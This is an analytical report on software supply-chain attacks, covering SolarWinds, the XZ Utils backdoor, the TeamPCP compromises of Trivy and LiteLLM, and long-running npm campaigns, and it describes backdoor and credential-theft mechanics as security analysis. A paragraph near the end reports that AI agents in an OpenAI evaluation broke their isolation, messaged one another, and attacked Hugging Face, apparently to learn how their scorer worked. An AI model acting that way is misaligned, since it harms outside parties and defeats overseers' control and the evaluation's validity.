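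| After the wait | SUNBURST looks up unusual subdomains | Customers, DNS operators | A program contacting a cloud service | The attackers choosing victims |
| June 2020 | Attackers remove their code from SolarWinds | SolarWinds | A deleted file | Removal of evidence while customers' copies still worked |
| Late November 2020 | An intruder registers a phone at FireEye | FireEye | An employee with a new phone | The first clue that led to Orion |

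There is evidence that a detector examining a single file could have raised the alarm much earlier. CrowdStrike's *Stellar Performances* says the company ran SUNSPOT through a machine-learning model released in September 2019, about five months before the attackers apparently built the file. The model flagged it with high confidence. An alert about an unknown program on the build server would have pointed to the attack much more directly than FireEye's alert about a phone. But this is a vendor's test of its own product on a file it already knew to be malicious, and one correct detection does not show how many harmless programs the model flags. CrowdStrike also advises against relying only on this kind of analysis for sophisticated attacks.

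### Two years of useful work on XZ Utils

The XZ Utils attacker gained the right to publish releases from the project itself, and so did not need to break into a build server. Lasse Collin had maintained the compression library since 2009, largely alone. Several Linux distributions indirectly load the library into the OpenSSH server, which lets administrators log in to a machine remotely. OpenSSH does not need the library, but these distributions modify OpenSSH to report to systemd, which manages a machine's services, and systemd's library depends on XZ.

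*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs the XZ Utils attack from 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the code), 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages. A contributor using the name Jia Tan sent the first patch, a small file of editor settings, on 29 October 2021, then sent more patches and competently reviewed other people's code. *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (2024) describes both the first commit and the later promotion to maintainer as "uneventful", because overstretched projects add new maintainers all the time.

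In May and June 2022, two accounts new to the mailing list pressed Collin to bring in more maintainers. Przymus and Durieux think the attacker probably created accounts like these to apply pressure. Jia Tan gained write access to the repository that year. In December 2022, Jia Tan set up the project's GitHub organisation, replaced Collin's contact address with a new one and published a release for the first time.

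Most of Jia Tan's contributions were to documentation and translations, which reviewers rarely examine closely. Jia Tan also answered users' questions and maintained the automated tests. Collin later reviewed almost three years of commits and confirmed eight as malicious.

Przymus and Durieux still cannot say whether one change to XZ was an honest improvement or part of the attack. In June 2023, a contributor called Hans Jansen added support for ifunc, a feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function while a program is loading. The change made XZ slightly faster, and the backdoor later relied on it. Jansen's account had little other activity and contributed nothing after the backdoor was discovered.

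### A backdoor activated only in the release archive

The attacker divided the backdoor into two parts. The larger part was in two compressed files that Jia Tan added to the project's test data. Compression libraries need damaged and unusual files for testing, so unreadable data with a name like "bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz" did not look out of place. The other part was a line in a build script that extracted the hidden code. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reported that this line was only in the archives the project published for each release, not in the public repository. Release archives often contain extra generated files, so it was normal for them to differ from the repository.

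The script inserted the backdoor only on 64-bit Intel-compatible Linux machines with certain build tools, and only during the construction of a Debian or RPM package, the formats that most large distributions use. A developer who compiled the library for personal use got a clean copy. Once installed, the backdoor checked for a debugger and activated only inside the OpenSSH server, where it replaced a function that checks login keys. An attacker with the right private key could then run commands before logging in, while everyone else's logins still worked.

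*On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) dates the test files to 23 February 2024, a day before Jia Tan released version 5.6.0. Przymus and Durieux date the first backdoor commit to 22 January, a month earlier. After the release, the Hans Jansen account urged some distributions to adopt the new version. The release came with signature files. In the mailing-list discussion of Freund's disclosure, Liguori (2024) concluded that the attacker clearly had access to the signing key. As at SolarWinds, a valid signature identified the publisher but could not reveal the backdoor.

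Over the previous weeks, Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, had noticed that remote logins on Debian test systems used a lot of processor time. Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors, had also reported problems in the XZ library. He measured a rejected login at 0.807 seconds with the backdoor and 0.299 seconds without it. The extra time came from a slow search through the program's tables of function names, which Freund says led him to investigate.

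Jia Tan had responded to the Valgrind errors in early March by changing the test files and publishing version 5.6.1 as a supposed fix. The errors were a visible symptom of the attack, but the attacker wrote the fix and used it to make the backdoor harder to notice. Any process that sends reports to a project's maintainers has this weakness. Freund avoided it by writing to Debian's security team and a private list for Linux distributions.

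| Date | Action | Who could see it | What it looked like alone | What it meant afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first patch | Mailing-list readers | A small courtesy | The start of building trust |
| May–June 2022 | New accounts press Collin to add maintainers | Mailing-list readers | Impatient users | Probably pressure organised by the attacker |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan sets up the GitHub organisation and publishes a release | Everyone | A volunteer modernising the project | Control over releases and incoming reports |
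| June 2023 | Hans Jansen adds ifunc support | Collin, other reviewers | A small gain in speed | A feature the backdoor needed; intent still unclear |
| 23 February 2024 | Jia Tan adds two test files | Everyone | Sample data for a compression library | The hidden payload |
| 24 February 2024 | Jia Tan releases version 5.6.0 | Anyone comparing the archive with the repository | A release with the usual generated files | Activation of the payload |
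| 4–9 March 2024 | Valgrind reports errors, and version 5.6.1 "fixes" them | Testers, distributions | A bug and its repair | The attacker repairing the backdoor |
| 28 March 2024 | Freund traces the slow logins | Freund | A delay of half a second | The discovery |

Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package. He found the true source by comparing the published archive with the repository, but much remained unknown. Florian Weimer isolated the injected code, and Vegard Nossum wrote a script to find vulnerable machines. On the day of the disclosure, Delalande (2024) asked for extra scrutiny of recent Linux kernel patches that involved the same person. Freund did not mention the 2022 pressure on Collin in his message; researchers found it in the mailing-list archives.

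In both cases, a minor anomaly prompted the investigation but revealed only one part of the attack. Investigators found the rest by combining records that different parties held. They could link some records through shared identifiers, such as the encoded network names in SUNBURST's lookups or the account name on Jia Tan's commits. Without a shared identifier, they often couldn't confirm a link, which is why nobody can say for certain whether Jia Tan and Hans Jansen were the same attacker.

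### Did the history of XZ contain a usable warning?

Anyone who reads Jia Tan's history today can find warning signs in it. Przymus and Durieux mention sudden changes in expertise and an unusual amount of time spent on the project, but conclude that such behaviour is often indistinguishable from that of a keen and skilled volunteer. They also acknowledge hindsight bias, and had several researchers check the interpretations independently. That reduces individual error, but all the researchers already knew about the backdoor, so they could share the same bias.

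*An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (2025) proposes numerical scores for a project's exposure to such attacks and uses XZ to validate them. XZ gets the maximum of 1.0 on two measures of how much important Debian software depends on it. It gets 0.21 for community popularity and 0.58 on a measure of code review, and the paper interprets the latter as inconsistent checking. The paper concludes that the attack fits its model closely. But the two highest scores describe the library's importance, and they would have been the same if Jia Tan had never appeared. They can help a defender decide which projects deserve protection, but they cannot show that an attack is under way. A good fit with one known attack also doesn't show how many safe projects would score similarly.

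The criteria in *Beneath the Mask* (2025) concern the contributor's behaviour and are easier to test. They cover people who merge their own changes without review after limited involvement in a project, and people who have made an unusually large share of contributions for their time there. A monitor could check both criteria before any malicious code appears. However, the paper derived them from observations of Jia Tan, so XZ cannot serve as an independent test. Their usefulness depends on how many honest contributors also meet them.

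The XZ history alone cannot supply that number, but it does show how common one suspicious pattern is. Contributors to a small open-source project normally come once and leave, although investigators found it striking that some XZ accounts made a few contributions and vanished. Przymus and Durieux count 24 developers active between June 2023 and January 2024, only four of whom had taken part in the preceding phase. Only five of the 19 developers active in the final phase had contributed before, so at least 19 of the 24 had disappeared by then, and most of them had older accounts with credible histories.

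The arithmetic of rare events from the previous section also applies to new maintainers. Suppose 100,000 projects each take on a new maintainer, and one of these maintainers is an attacker. A sign that fits the attacker and 1% of the honest newcomers will flag about 1,000 honest people. Someone would have to examine each of them, and for XZ a full examination meant going through almost three years of commits. A second sign that also fits 1% of honest newcomers would reduce the 1,000 to 10, but only if the two signs were independent, which they probably are not. In a project with a single tired maintainer, an eager newcomer will both do a large share of the work and merge changes without review, because nobody else is available to review them.

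In a fair test, researchers would rank XZ among thousands of comparable projects, using only data available at some date before the backdoor, such as the end of 2022, and without adjusting their criteria to fit XZ. They would then report how many honest projects ranked higher. If only a handful did, the history contained a usable warning, but if thousands did, the signs became meaningful only after Freund's discovery.

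### What two discovered attacks cannot show

Both investigations started with an anomaly, but this would be true of any discovered attack, because someone has to notice a first clue. Defenders therefore cannot use these two cases to estimate how often a slow attack produces an anomaly that someone notices. The two cases could be the only such attacks, or 1% of 200.

Attacks that remain hidden may also differ from the ones in the case reports. The XZ backdoor was slow at one step, and a faster version might not have caught Freund's attention. The SolarWinds attackers registered a phone at a company whose business is investigating intrusions. Attackers who avoid such mistakes are missing from the evidence, as are those who gave up because a maintainer declined their help, so the two cases cannot establish whether two years of preparation is typical.

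The people who made the discoveries were also unusual. Freund could trace the processor's execution step by step, and FireEye could assign more than 100 people to its own case. Mandia testified that the other victims of the SolarWinds attack did not know about it until law enforcement or a business partner told them. Some victims of the same attackers may have taken much longer to find out. DomainTools, which analyses internet domains, cites a report by the security firm Volexity on several earlier intrusions in which the attackers went undetected for several years. Researchers tied those intrusions to the SolarWinds attackers only afterwards.

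## Case reports of linked compromises: from Trivy to LiteLLM

In February and March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP moved from one project to another within days, using credentials stolen from one to attack the next. The SolarWinds and XZ attackers had each spent years on a single product. TeamPCP's victims included Trivy, which scans software for known vulnerabilities, and LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to AI models. Several of the malicious releases were online for only a few hours. The campaign lasted about a month, during which Trivy's maintainer, Aqua Security, twice thought it had shut the attackers out.

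### A repair that left the attackers inside

Developers often run the Trivy security scanner in their build pipelines through a GitHub Action, a ready-made step that a pipeline fetches from another project. The scanner may then have access to the credentials that the pipeline uses to publish software, so an attacker who controls the scanner could steal them.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first theft to late February, when the attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub workflows and stole a token with wide privileges. Trivy's team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but the attackers still had at least one that worked. The team had seen a theft and knew the cause, so it was reasonable to conclude that new credentials would stop the attack.

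Aqua admits, in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), that it did not revoke all the credentials at once and that replacing them took a few days. Such a delay can let attackers keep their access. Suppose a pipeline has two credentials, A and B, and the attackers hold A. If the team replaces B on Monday and A on Wednesday, the attackers can use A on Tuesday to read the new B, so they still have a valid credential after the team has replaced both. Aqua says only that this could have happened. Wiz (2026), a cloud security company, attributes the next attack to credentials from the first breach that Aqua had not replaced.

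In either explanation, once the team considered the incident resolved, it had no particular reason to distrust its own accounts, so an attacker using one appeared to be doing the project's normal work. The next attack came 18 days after the disclosure.

At 17:43 UTC on 19 March the attackers changed 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's main GitHub Action. A version tag is a label that points to a particular state of the code, and many pipelines run whatever it currently points to. The attackers copied the original author, date and description onto each altered version. This left contradictions, such as a change dated 2021 that built on code from March 2026, but a developer would have noticed them only by studying an old version's history. The attackers also used aqua-bot, an automation account, to publish a malicious version of Trivy itself, 0.69.4.

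Trivy's users had little reason to suspect an attack. The malicious code ran before the real scan, so they still got the results they expected. It sent the stolen data to an address that differed from that of Aqua, Trivy's maker, by two swapped letters, so in a network log the traffic looked like a scanner contacting its maker. Users would have been suspicious if they had known that dozens of old tags had moved on the same afternoon. This was easy to see across the whole Trivy project, but not from inside one pipeline.

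Aqua's team discovered the attack and began removing the malicious versions within three hours. On 22 March, however, the attackers made internal Aqua repositories public and published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a registry of images, which package software with everything it needs to run. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns everyone who downloaded the affected images up to the early hours of 23 March. Aqua's commercial products were not affected, partly because Aqua adds changes from the public version of Trivy to them only after a delay and a review.

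Companies that used Trivy had to decide how to respond before they knew much about the attack. Robert (2026), who followed the case on his blog, criticises Aqua for taking 13 days after 19 March to publish a useful level of detail.

### A scan that passed at LiteLLM

On 23 March attackers tampered with GitHub Actions and editor extensions from Checkmarx, another security company. Help Net Security and Akamai (2026) both report that the attack followed the same pattern as the one on Trivy. A shared pattern is weaker evidence of a link than a traced credential, and it doesn't explain how the attackers got into Checkmarx. If they used a credential stolen through Trivy, Checkmarx could have found it in time using the indicators of compromise that Aqua had published on 20 March.

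The link to LiteLLM is better documented. LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check, and *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three weaknesses that allowed the compromised scanner to do harm. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps, including permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI. The pipeline also did not specify a version of Trivy, so it could pick up a malicious one. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, present this as their current understanding, whereas PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the token's exposure to Trivy without reservation.

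LiteLLM saw a routine scan finish, which gave no cause for alarm. It could have learned otherwise by checking its build logs against Aqua's public notice of 20 March, which listed the safe versions and the indicators of compromise. Aqua advised anyone who might have run a malicious version to replace every credential the pipeline could reach. Each company held part of the evidence for this link, but Aqua's part had been public for four days.

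On 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they apparently bypassed the official pipeline and sent both versions directly to PyPI. The public source code never contained the malware, so a developer who checked the repository would have found nothing wrong. The uploads looked routine too, because they used valid credentials and the project publishes new versions often. To find the discrepancy, someone had to compare the packages on PyPI with the repository.

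### The photograph that identified the package

Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, was the first to raise the alarm. *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (McMahon, 2026) is the record of his investigation, which he carried out with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. At 10:58 his code editor started an MCP server that depended on LiteLLM, and the installer fetched version 1.82.8 six minutes after its upload. His own project specified a much older version, but the MCP server did not. His laptop was soon running 11,000 processes, and at 11:09 he forced it to shut down.

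Claude Code first judged the encoded commands on his screen to be harmless, because programming tools often pass code around in that form. It suggested that one of its own sessions had got stuck in a loop, and later that an editor update had gone wrong. Both explanations fit the laptop's logs, and the forced shutdown had prevented the system from saving more.

McMahon had photographed the screen, so he typed in the first characters of one command from the photo and searched the installed software for them. The same characters appeared in a LiteLLM file, which linked the process to the package. By 11:40 he knew he was dealing with credential theft, not a computer fault.

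McMahon still had to find out whether the problem was only on his machine. The package's official list of contents included the malicious file, so the file had come from PyPI. GitHub had no version tag for 1.82.8. A missing tag proves little by itself, since a maintainer can publish first and add the tag later, but together with the file it suggested that someone had stolen publishing access. He downloaded a fresh copy into an isolated environment, found the same file and wrote to PyPI at 11:58. He deleted the malicious files, but when he later reopened his editor, it triggered the package again.

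McMahon was also lucky that the malware had a bug. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (McMahon, 2026) explains that the bug made the malware keep restarting itself, which caused the flood of processes. Version 1.82.7 did not contain the file with this bug, and although it had been online longer, McMahon added it to his public warning only at 12:30. If the attackers had published only version 1.82.7, the discovery could have taken much longer.

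As with XZ, reports sent through one channel reached the attackers. In *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, Proulx (2026) found that the attackers used a hijacked GitHub account to close the public discussion of the compromise, and McMahon saw hundreds of bots flood it with comments. PyPI received 13 reports through its own reporting channel.

Reports differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM reported about 40 minutes, but this cannot be right because McMahon downloaded his fresh copy 66 minutes after the upload. PyPI reported two hours and 32 minutes and counted more than 119,000 downloads. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts the exposure at about three hours.

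Other companies needed this figure to decide which of their builds to check. LiteLLM told them to check everything installed until 16:00 UTC, which covers all the estimates. But the scripts in the same notice searched only up to 12:44 by default, and by PyPI's figures the quarantine began at about 13:11. A company that ran a script with the default setting could have missed an infected build and concluded that it was safe.

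### Credentials that only the attackers could list

Three days later, malicious versions of a package from the telephone-services company Telnyx appeared on PyPI, and Datadog attributes them to the same campaign. By then, the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises were widely known among security teams. PyPI also attributes the Telnyx release to a token exposed through Trivy, so the attackers may have held the token for up to eight days.

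PyPI could not distinguish this token from any other valid one, and only the attackers had a full list of what they had stolen. The first report arrived an hour and 45 minutes after the upload. PyPI's automatic quarantine worked as intended once enough trusted reporters had flagged the release, but the package was still exposed for three hours and 42 minutes, over an hour longer than LiteLLM.

Part of the stolen data came to light in August, when the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the March LiteLLM attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security. This is a count of exposed organisations, not of those the attackers later entered. In March, Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, had predicted that intrusions and extortion attempts would follow, according to Infosecurity Magazine's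 *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026).

### Why attackers want LiteLLM

An application that uses models from several companies normally needs separate code and a separate API key (a password for a paid online service) for each. LiteLLM replaces the separate code with one interface, so its users tend to store all their keys where it can read them. Many companies also run it as a gateway, a shared server that forwards requests from all their applications. An attacker who compromises the gateway can get the whole company's keys without breaking into any model provider.

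The package is also downloaded over 95 million times a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), on Mozilla.ai's blog. Much of its use is indirect, as it was for McMahon. FutureSearch (2026) examined 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88% allowed the malicious versions. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all installations took the newest version available.

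Criminals can use stolen keys within hours. After a second compromise of LiteLLM, in October 2026, the attacker took about four and a half hours to begin testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could access, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). Wiz links this to a known type of fraud in which criminals run AI models on other people's accounts, leaving the account owners to pay.

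### Confirmed harm to AI companies

AI companies have confirmed much less damage than the number of downloads might suggest. Proulx reports that the attackers defaced 15 repositories belonging to the company behind LiteLLM, made 70 of its private ones public and wiped 182 personal repositories. At FutureSearch, McMahon had to treat the credentials on his laptop as stolen, but he calls the damage minimal and says no user data leaked.

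OpenAI became a victim in May through TanStack, a collection of tools for building web applications. On 11 May attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 TanStack packages. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* attributes this attack to TeamPCP too. Sharma notes that the attackers published the files through TanStack's own trusted release pipeline, so users received the malware from the usual source.

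OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the malware reached two employees' devices. The attackers gained access to some of the internal source code repositories these employees could open, and they took a limited amount of credential material. OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached user data or production systems, altered its software, or used the stolen credentials. It hired an outside forensics firm, but readers can't check these conclusions against the logs.

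OpenAI had two advantages over the first victims of such a campaign. Researchers had already publicly described the malware, and the activity on OpenAI's systems matched their descriptions. The company was also introducing a waiting period for newly published packages after an earlier compromise of the JavaScript library Axios, but the two affected devices had not yet received the new settings. According to OpenAI, those settings would have blocked the download.

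The case also shows why a company might not revoke every credential at once. The affected repositories contained the certificates OpenAI uses to sign its applications. If it had revoked the macOS certificate immediately, Apple's security system could have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine OpenAI programs. OpenAI set the revocation for 12 June, a month after its announcement. In the meantime, it arranged to block new notarisation, the approval that macOS requires by default, for anything signed with the old certificate, so a thief could do little with it while it remained valid. Aqua had no comparable protection during the days it took to replace its credentials.

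### The key that LiteLLM left valid

After March, LiteLLM made its release process much stricter. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed images, a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish, and Trusted Publishers, which replace permanent publishing credentials with short-lived ones. However, on 21 October the company's own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

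LiteLLM at first believed that the attacker had taken engineers' tokens from the logs of an exposed server, the explanation given in the opening section. Two days after the release, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traced the attack to a master key that somebody at the company had put in a public repository in May. According to further details from the analysis quoted in The Vanguard USA, the key opened an experimental platform for AI agents. The team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked this one.

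On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave access to all the organisation's repositories. The attacker then ran workflows that collected similar tokens from two engineers. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before*, reports that the security company Socket found these workflows in LiteLLM's repository.

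Earlier in the week of the malicious release, LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed the rule about the office laptop so that two engineers could deliver urgent fixes to customers. The attacker started the release with one stolen token, approved it with another, and then deleted the workflow records. PyPI quarantined the release after an hour and 41 minutes, by which time it had been downloaded about 49,000 times.

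The pipeline recorded this as a properly approved release, and the signature was genuine. Three facts could have changed that conclusion: the engineers had not approved anything, unfamiliar workflows had run 11 days earlier, and a key marked for revocation still worked. In the March attack the decisive evidence was spread over several organisations, but this time most of it was available to LiteLLM. The container image's build records also named the wrong source, "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm".

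The table compares how long the owners of four credentials had between the first warning and the attack. For Telnyx and for LiteLLM's PyPI token, the first warning was Aqua's public notice about Trivy.

| Credential | First warning | Attackers use it | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy's GitHub credentials | 1 March | 19 March | 18 days |
| LiteLLM's PyPI token | 20 March | 24 March | 4 days |
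| Telnyx's PyPI token | 20 March | 27 March | 7 days |
| LiteLLM's master key | Late May | 10 October | Over 4 months |

These warnings were strong, so a more sensitive detector would not have solved the problem. Aqua knew about a theft and LiteLLM knew about an exposed key. Both responded, but neither made sure that every affected credential had stopped working. LiteLLM and Telnyx would also have had to recognise that a warning about another company's scanner applied to their own publishing rights.

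### Divided evidence at Hugging Face

Evidence of a fast intrusion can be just as divided between organisations. Hugging Face, the model registry, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that intruders had attacked it between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the attack to OpenAI's own AI agents, which were taking part in a security evaluation. OpenAI realised this only on 20 July. Hugging Face had the evidence of the intrusion, while OpenAI had the records of the agents' actions, messages and reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR also concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning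 how the evaluation's scorer worked, which Hugging Face could not have established from its own logs.

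## What package registries and threat researchers observe over years

Most malicious packages researchers have catalogued are crude and act immediately. Campaigns as long as the one against XZ Utils are a small minority of observed attacks. Nobody knows what share of all attacks they make up, because researchers can only catalogue attacks that someone has found.

### Packages that act at installation

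Tan and colleagues analysed 16,272 malicious packages collected by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Of the packages with a labelled trigger, 99.7% act at installation (15,583) or at download (594), and only 46 have a different trigger.

This is strong evidence that checking one package at a time is worthwhile. A registry can install each new package in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and watch what it does. If the package reads password files and contacts an unknown server, the registry can block it without knowing anything about the attacker's other work. Over 90% of the labelled packages have at least one of the three most common functions in the collection, which are fetching further code, sending out data and stealing credentials. Most attempts at concealment are also simple. Of the 6,443 packages with a labelled evasion method, 98.7% encode or scramble their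 code, which makes it harder to read but does not stop a sandbox from observing what it does.

A package that acts at installation can still be part of a long campaign. Package counts also give more weight to fast attackers than to patient ones, who may publish fewer than ten packages in several years. According to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*, attackers linked to TeamPCP published 639 malicious versions of 323 npm packages within an hour on 19 May 2026.

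### Hours for popular packages, years for obscure ones

Registries have usually removed malicious versions of popular packages within a few hours. Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* reports that removal took about two hours for the JavaScript libraries debug and chalk and 16 other packages. Malicious versions of Axios, a library for sending web requests, were available from 00:21 to 03:20 UTC on 31 March 2026, according to *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026). The table adds the cases from earlier sections.

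| Malicious release | Registry | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| agent-framework, November 2026 | PyPI | 31 minutes, then about 8 minutes for a second release |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | PyPI | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| debug, chalk and 16 others, September 2025 | npm | About 2 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Axios, March 2026 | npm | About 3 hours |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | PyPI | 3 hours 42 minutes |

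Part of this time passes before anyone reports the package. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM in March about 73 minutes after McMahon wrote to the registry, and it quarantined Telnyx just under two hours after the first report.

These are prominent incidents, so they don't show how long a typical malicious package survives. Thousands of people install a new version of Axios within minutes, and one of them is likely to notice a fault. An obscure package has fewer users to notice one. Checkmarx's *Dozens of Machines Infected* (2024) describes an npm package, @0xengine/xmlrpc, that began as working code in October 2023 and became malicious in later versions. The attack was still active in November 2024. Checkmarx warns that a long, regular maintenance history does not make a package safe.

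### MALFEX

In October 2026, Checkmarx reported a campaign called MALFEX that had lasted even longer. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers have published eight malicious npm packages since August 2023. Clubic's *MALFEX* adds that Checkmarx attributes twelve packages to the same operator, four of them harmless. The malicious ones infect Windows computers in three ways and install programs that steal passwords or give the attacker remote control.

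The eight packages had 40,767 downloads by 1 October 2026, of which 37,419 were of function-flag, which draws pictures out of text characters. Downloads overstate the number of victims, since one build pipeline may fetch the same package many times and the malware affects only Windows. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* reports more than 100 million weekly downloads for Axios; at that rate, Axios reaches MALFEX's three-year total in about four minutes.

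Scanning single packages could still have helped against MALFEX. Function-flag starts its hidden download during installation, so a Windows sandbox had a reasonable chance of catching it. But three of the packages, including function-flag, were still on npm when Checkmarx last checked. Two of them had no entry in OSV, a public database of security advisories, and the entry for the third covered only two of its four malicious versions. A company that relied on those advisories would have had no warning about the package with over 90% of the downloads.

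Checkmarx connected the packages to each other by observing them over a longer period. Once an analyst knows that one operator published all twelve, she can examine the others as soon as one turns out to be malicious, and monitor the four harmless ones, which no scan would flag. Removing packages one by one is also a weak defence against an operator who expects it. ReversingLabs describes a different campaign, in which fake recruiters gave developers coding tasks that installed a malicious package. The campaign's parts were separate and replaceable, so it could continue after a registry or code host removed some of them.

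### How Amazon connected four npm compromises

In July 2026, Amazon reported that one North Korean group was behind four npm compromises. They affected the little-known package typo-crypto in March 2025, debug and chalk in September 2025, and Axios in March 2026. Others had already attributed the Axios attack to the group, which Microsoft calls Sapphire Sleet, but nobody had publicly linked that attack to the others. In an earlier AWS post, Amazon had treated the attack on debug and chalk as a separate campaign.

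Amazon's researchers worked backwards from the Axios compromise. While analysing the attackers' infrastructure and methods, they found a connection to a domain registered in 2025. The domain's history led them to a file in typo-crypto that imitated a well-known library. They then compared the four compromises and found reused code and similar methods, such as scripts that run at installation.

An installation script is weak evidence of who wrote it, because most malicious packages act at installation. A shared domain is much stronger evidence, because unrelated attackers rarely use the same one. For typo-crypto, Amazon published a domain, an address and file fingerprints that others can check. It gave no such list for debug and chalk, so that link is harder for outsiders to check. Amazon's own assessment is "medium confidence", which seems appropriate.

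The file in typo-crypto activated only when it received a particular input, so a sandbox that installed the package and waited would have detected nothing. Few people downloaded the package, so few could have noticed anything odd. The file was at least a year old when Amazon found it, and the search began only because the Axios attack had been discovered. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, called it a "rehearsal", according to CyberScoop's *A little-known npm package was North Korea’s warm-up act*.

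Moses also said that in all four cases the attackers had built a relationship with a maintainer. Amazon later corrected its report to say that this applied only to debug, chalk and Axios. Even for debug and chalk, Palo Alto Networks describes a much quicker attack than the years of work on XZ Utils. The attackers posed as npm support staff and told the maintainer to update his login security, and following their instructions gave them access to his account.

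Amazon's evidence therefore points to a long campaign of short attacks. These attacks are less closely linked than those from Trivy to LiteLLM, where credentials stolen in one attack enabled the next. Amazon describes a group that practised and then moved on to bigger targets, but reports no stolen credential connecting the four attacks. An investigator who studied only debug and chalk could have traced that attack from the phishing message to the malicious code without learning of typo-crypto.

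### Mastra

The same group probably next attacked Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI agents. On 17 June 2026, attackers used a maintainer's account to publish 141 malicious Mastra packages in 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Blamed for Mastra NPM Supply Chain Attack*. Likhith (2026), in *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack*, puts the affected packages at more than 1.1 million downloads a week.

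The attackers' only change to Mastra was to add a dependency on easy-day-js, a package that imitated a popular date library. Microsoft (2026) found that they had published a clean version of easy-day-js about 18 hours before the malicious one. A scan on the first day would have passed it. The Mastra packages accepted newer versions of the dependency, so npm automatically installed the malicious one.

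Microsoft's monitoring recorded the new version of Mastra eight minutes after its release. The warning sign was that a person had uploaded it by hand, using an address at an anonymous email service, whereas Mastra's build pipeline had released all the earlier versions. Mastra's public repository also contained no matching change to the code. A single event like this can justify an investigation, but recognising it as unusual requires a record of how earlier versions were published.

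Identifying the attackers took more evidence. On 19 June, Microsoft attributed the attack to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence, because the infrastructure and the attackers' behaviour after the infection matched the group's earlier activity. On some infected computers, the attackers had installed a second backdoor that Microsoft knew from previous campaigns. An analyst who had only the npm package could not have made these comparisons. Microsoft (2026) had attributed the Axios attack to the same group in the spring.

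Amazon's July report does not mention Mastra, so placing Mastra in the longer campaign depends on combining Amazon's conclusions with Microsoft's. The link between Mastra and Axios is better supported than the one between Mastra and typo-crypto, because Microsoft itself made the attributions for both Mastra and Axios. The attackers do not seem to have been interested in AI as such. Their malware searched for 166 types of cryptocurrency wallet, and Microsoft describes cryptocurrency theft as the group's main motive.

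### What a collection of caught packages leaves out

Typo-crypto shows why the 99.7% figure is hard to interpret. Tan and colleagues analysed a collection that records what packages do in isolated sandbox runs. A package that does nothing in a sandbox is less likely to be recognised as malicious, and so less likely to be in the collection. This is a form of survivorship bias, which arises when the cases available for study have passed through a filter related to the question.

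Suppose, using invented rates, that defenders catch 95% of the packages that act at installation or download, but only 5% of those that wait. The 46 waiting packages in the collection would then mean that about 920 had been published, and the other 16,177 would mean about 17,000. Packages that wait would make up about 5% of the total instead of 0.3%. For them to be as common as the others, defenders would have to catch only about one in 370 of them. That is possible, but the collection contains no evidence of it.

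Researchers have found several recent attacks that would partly escape a short sandbox run:

- Checkmarx's *ChainVeil* describes packages, active since at least May 2026, that act when a program first uses them, so installing them is not enough to reveal the malware.
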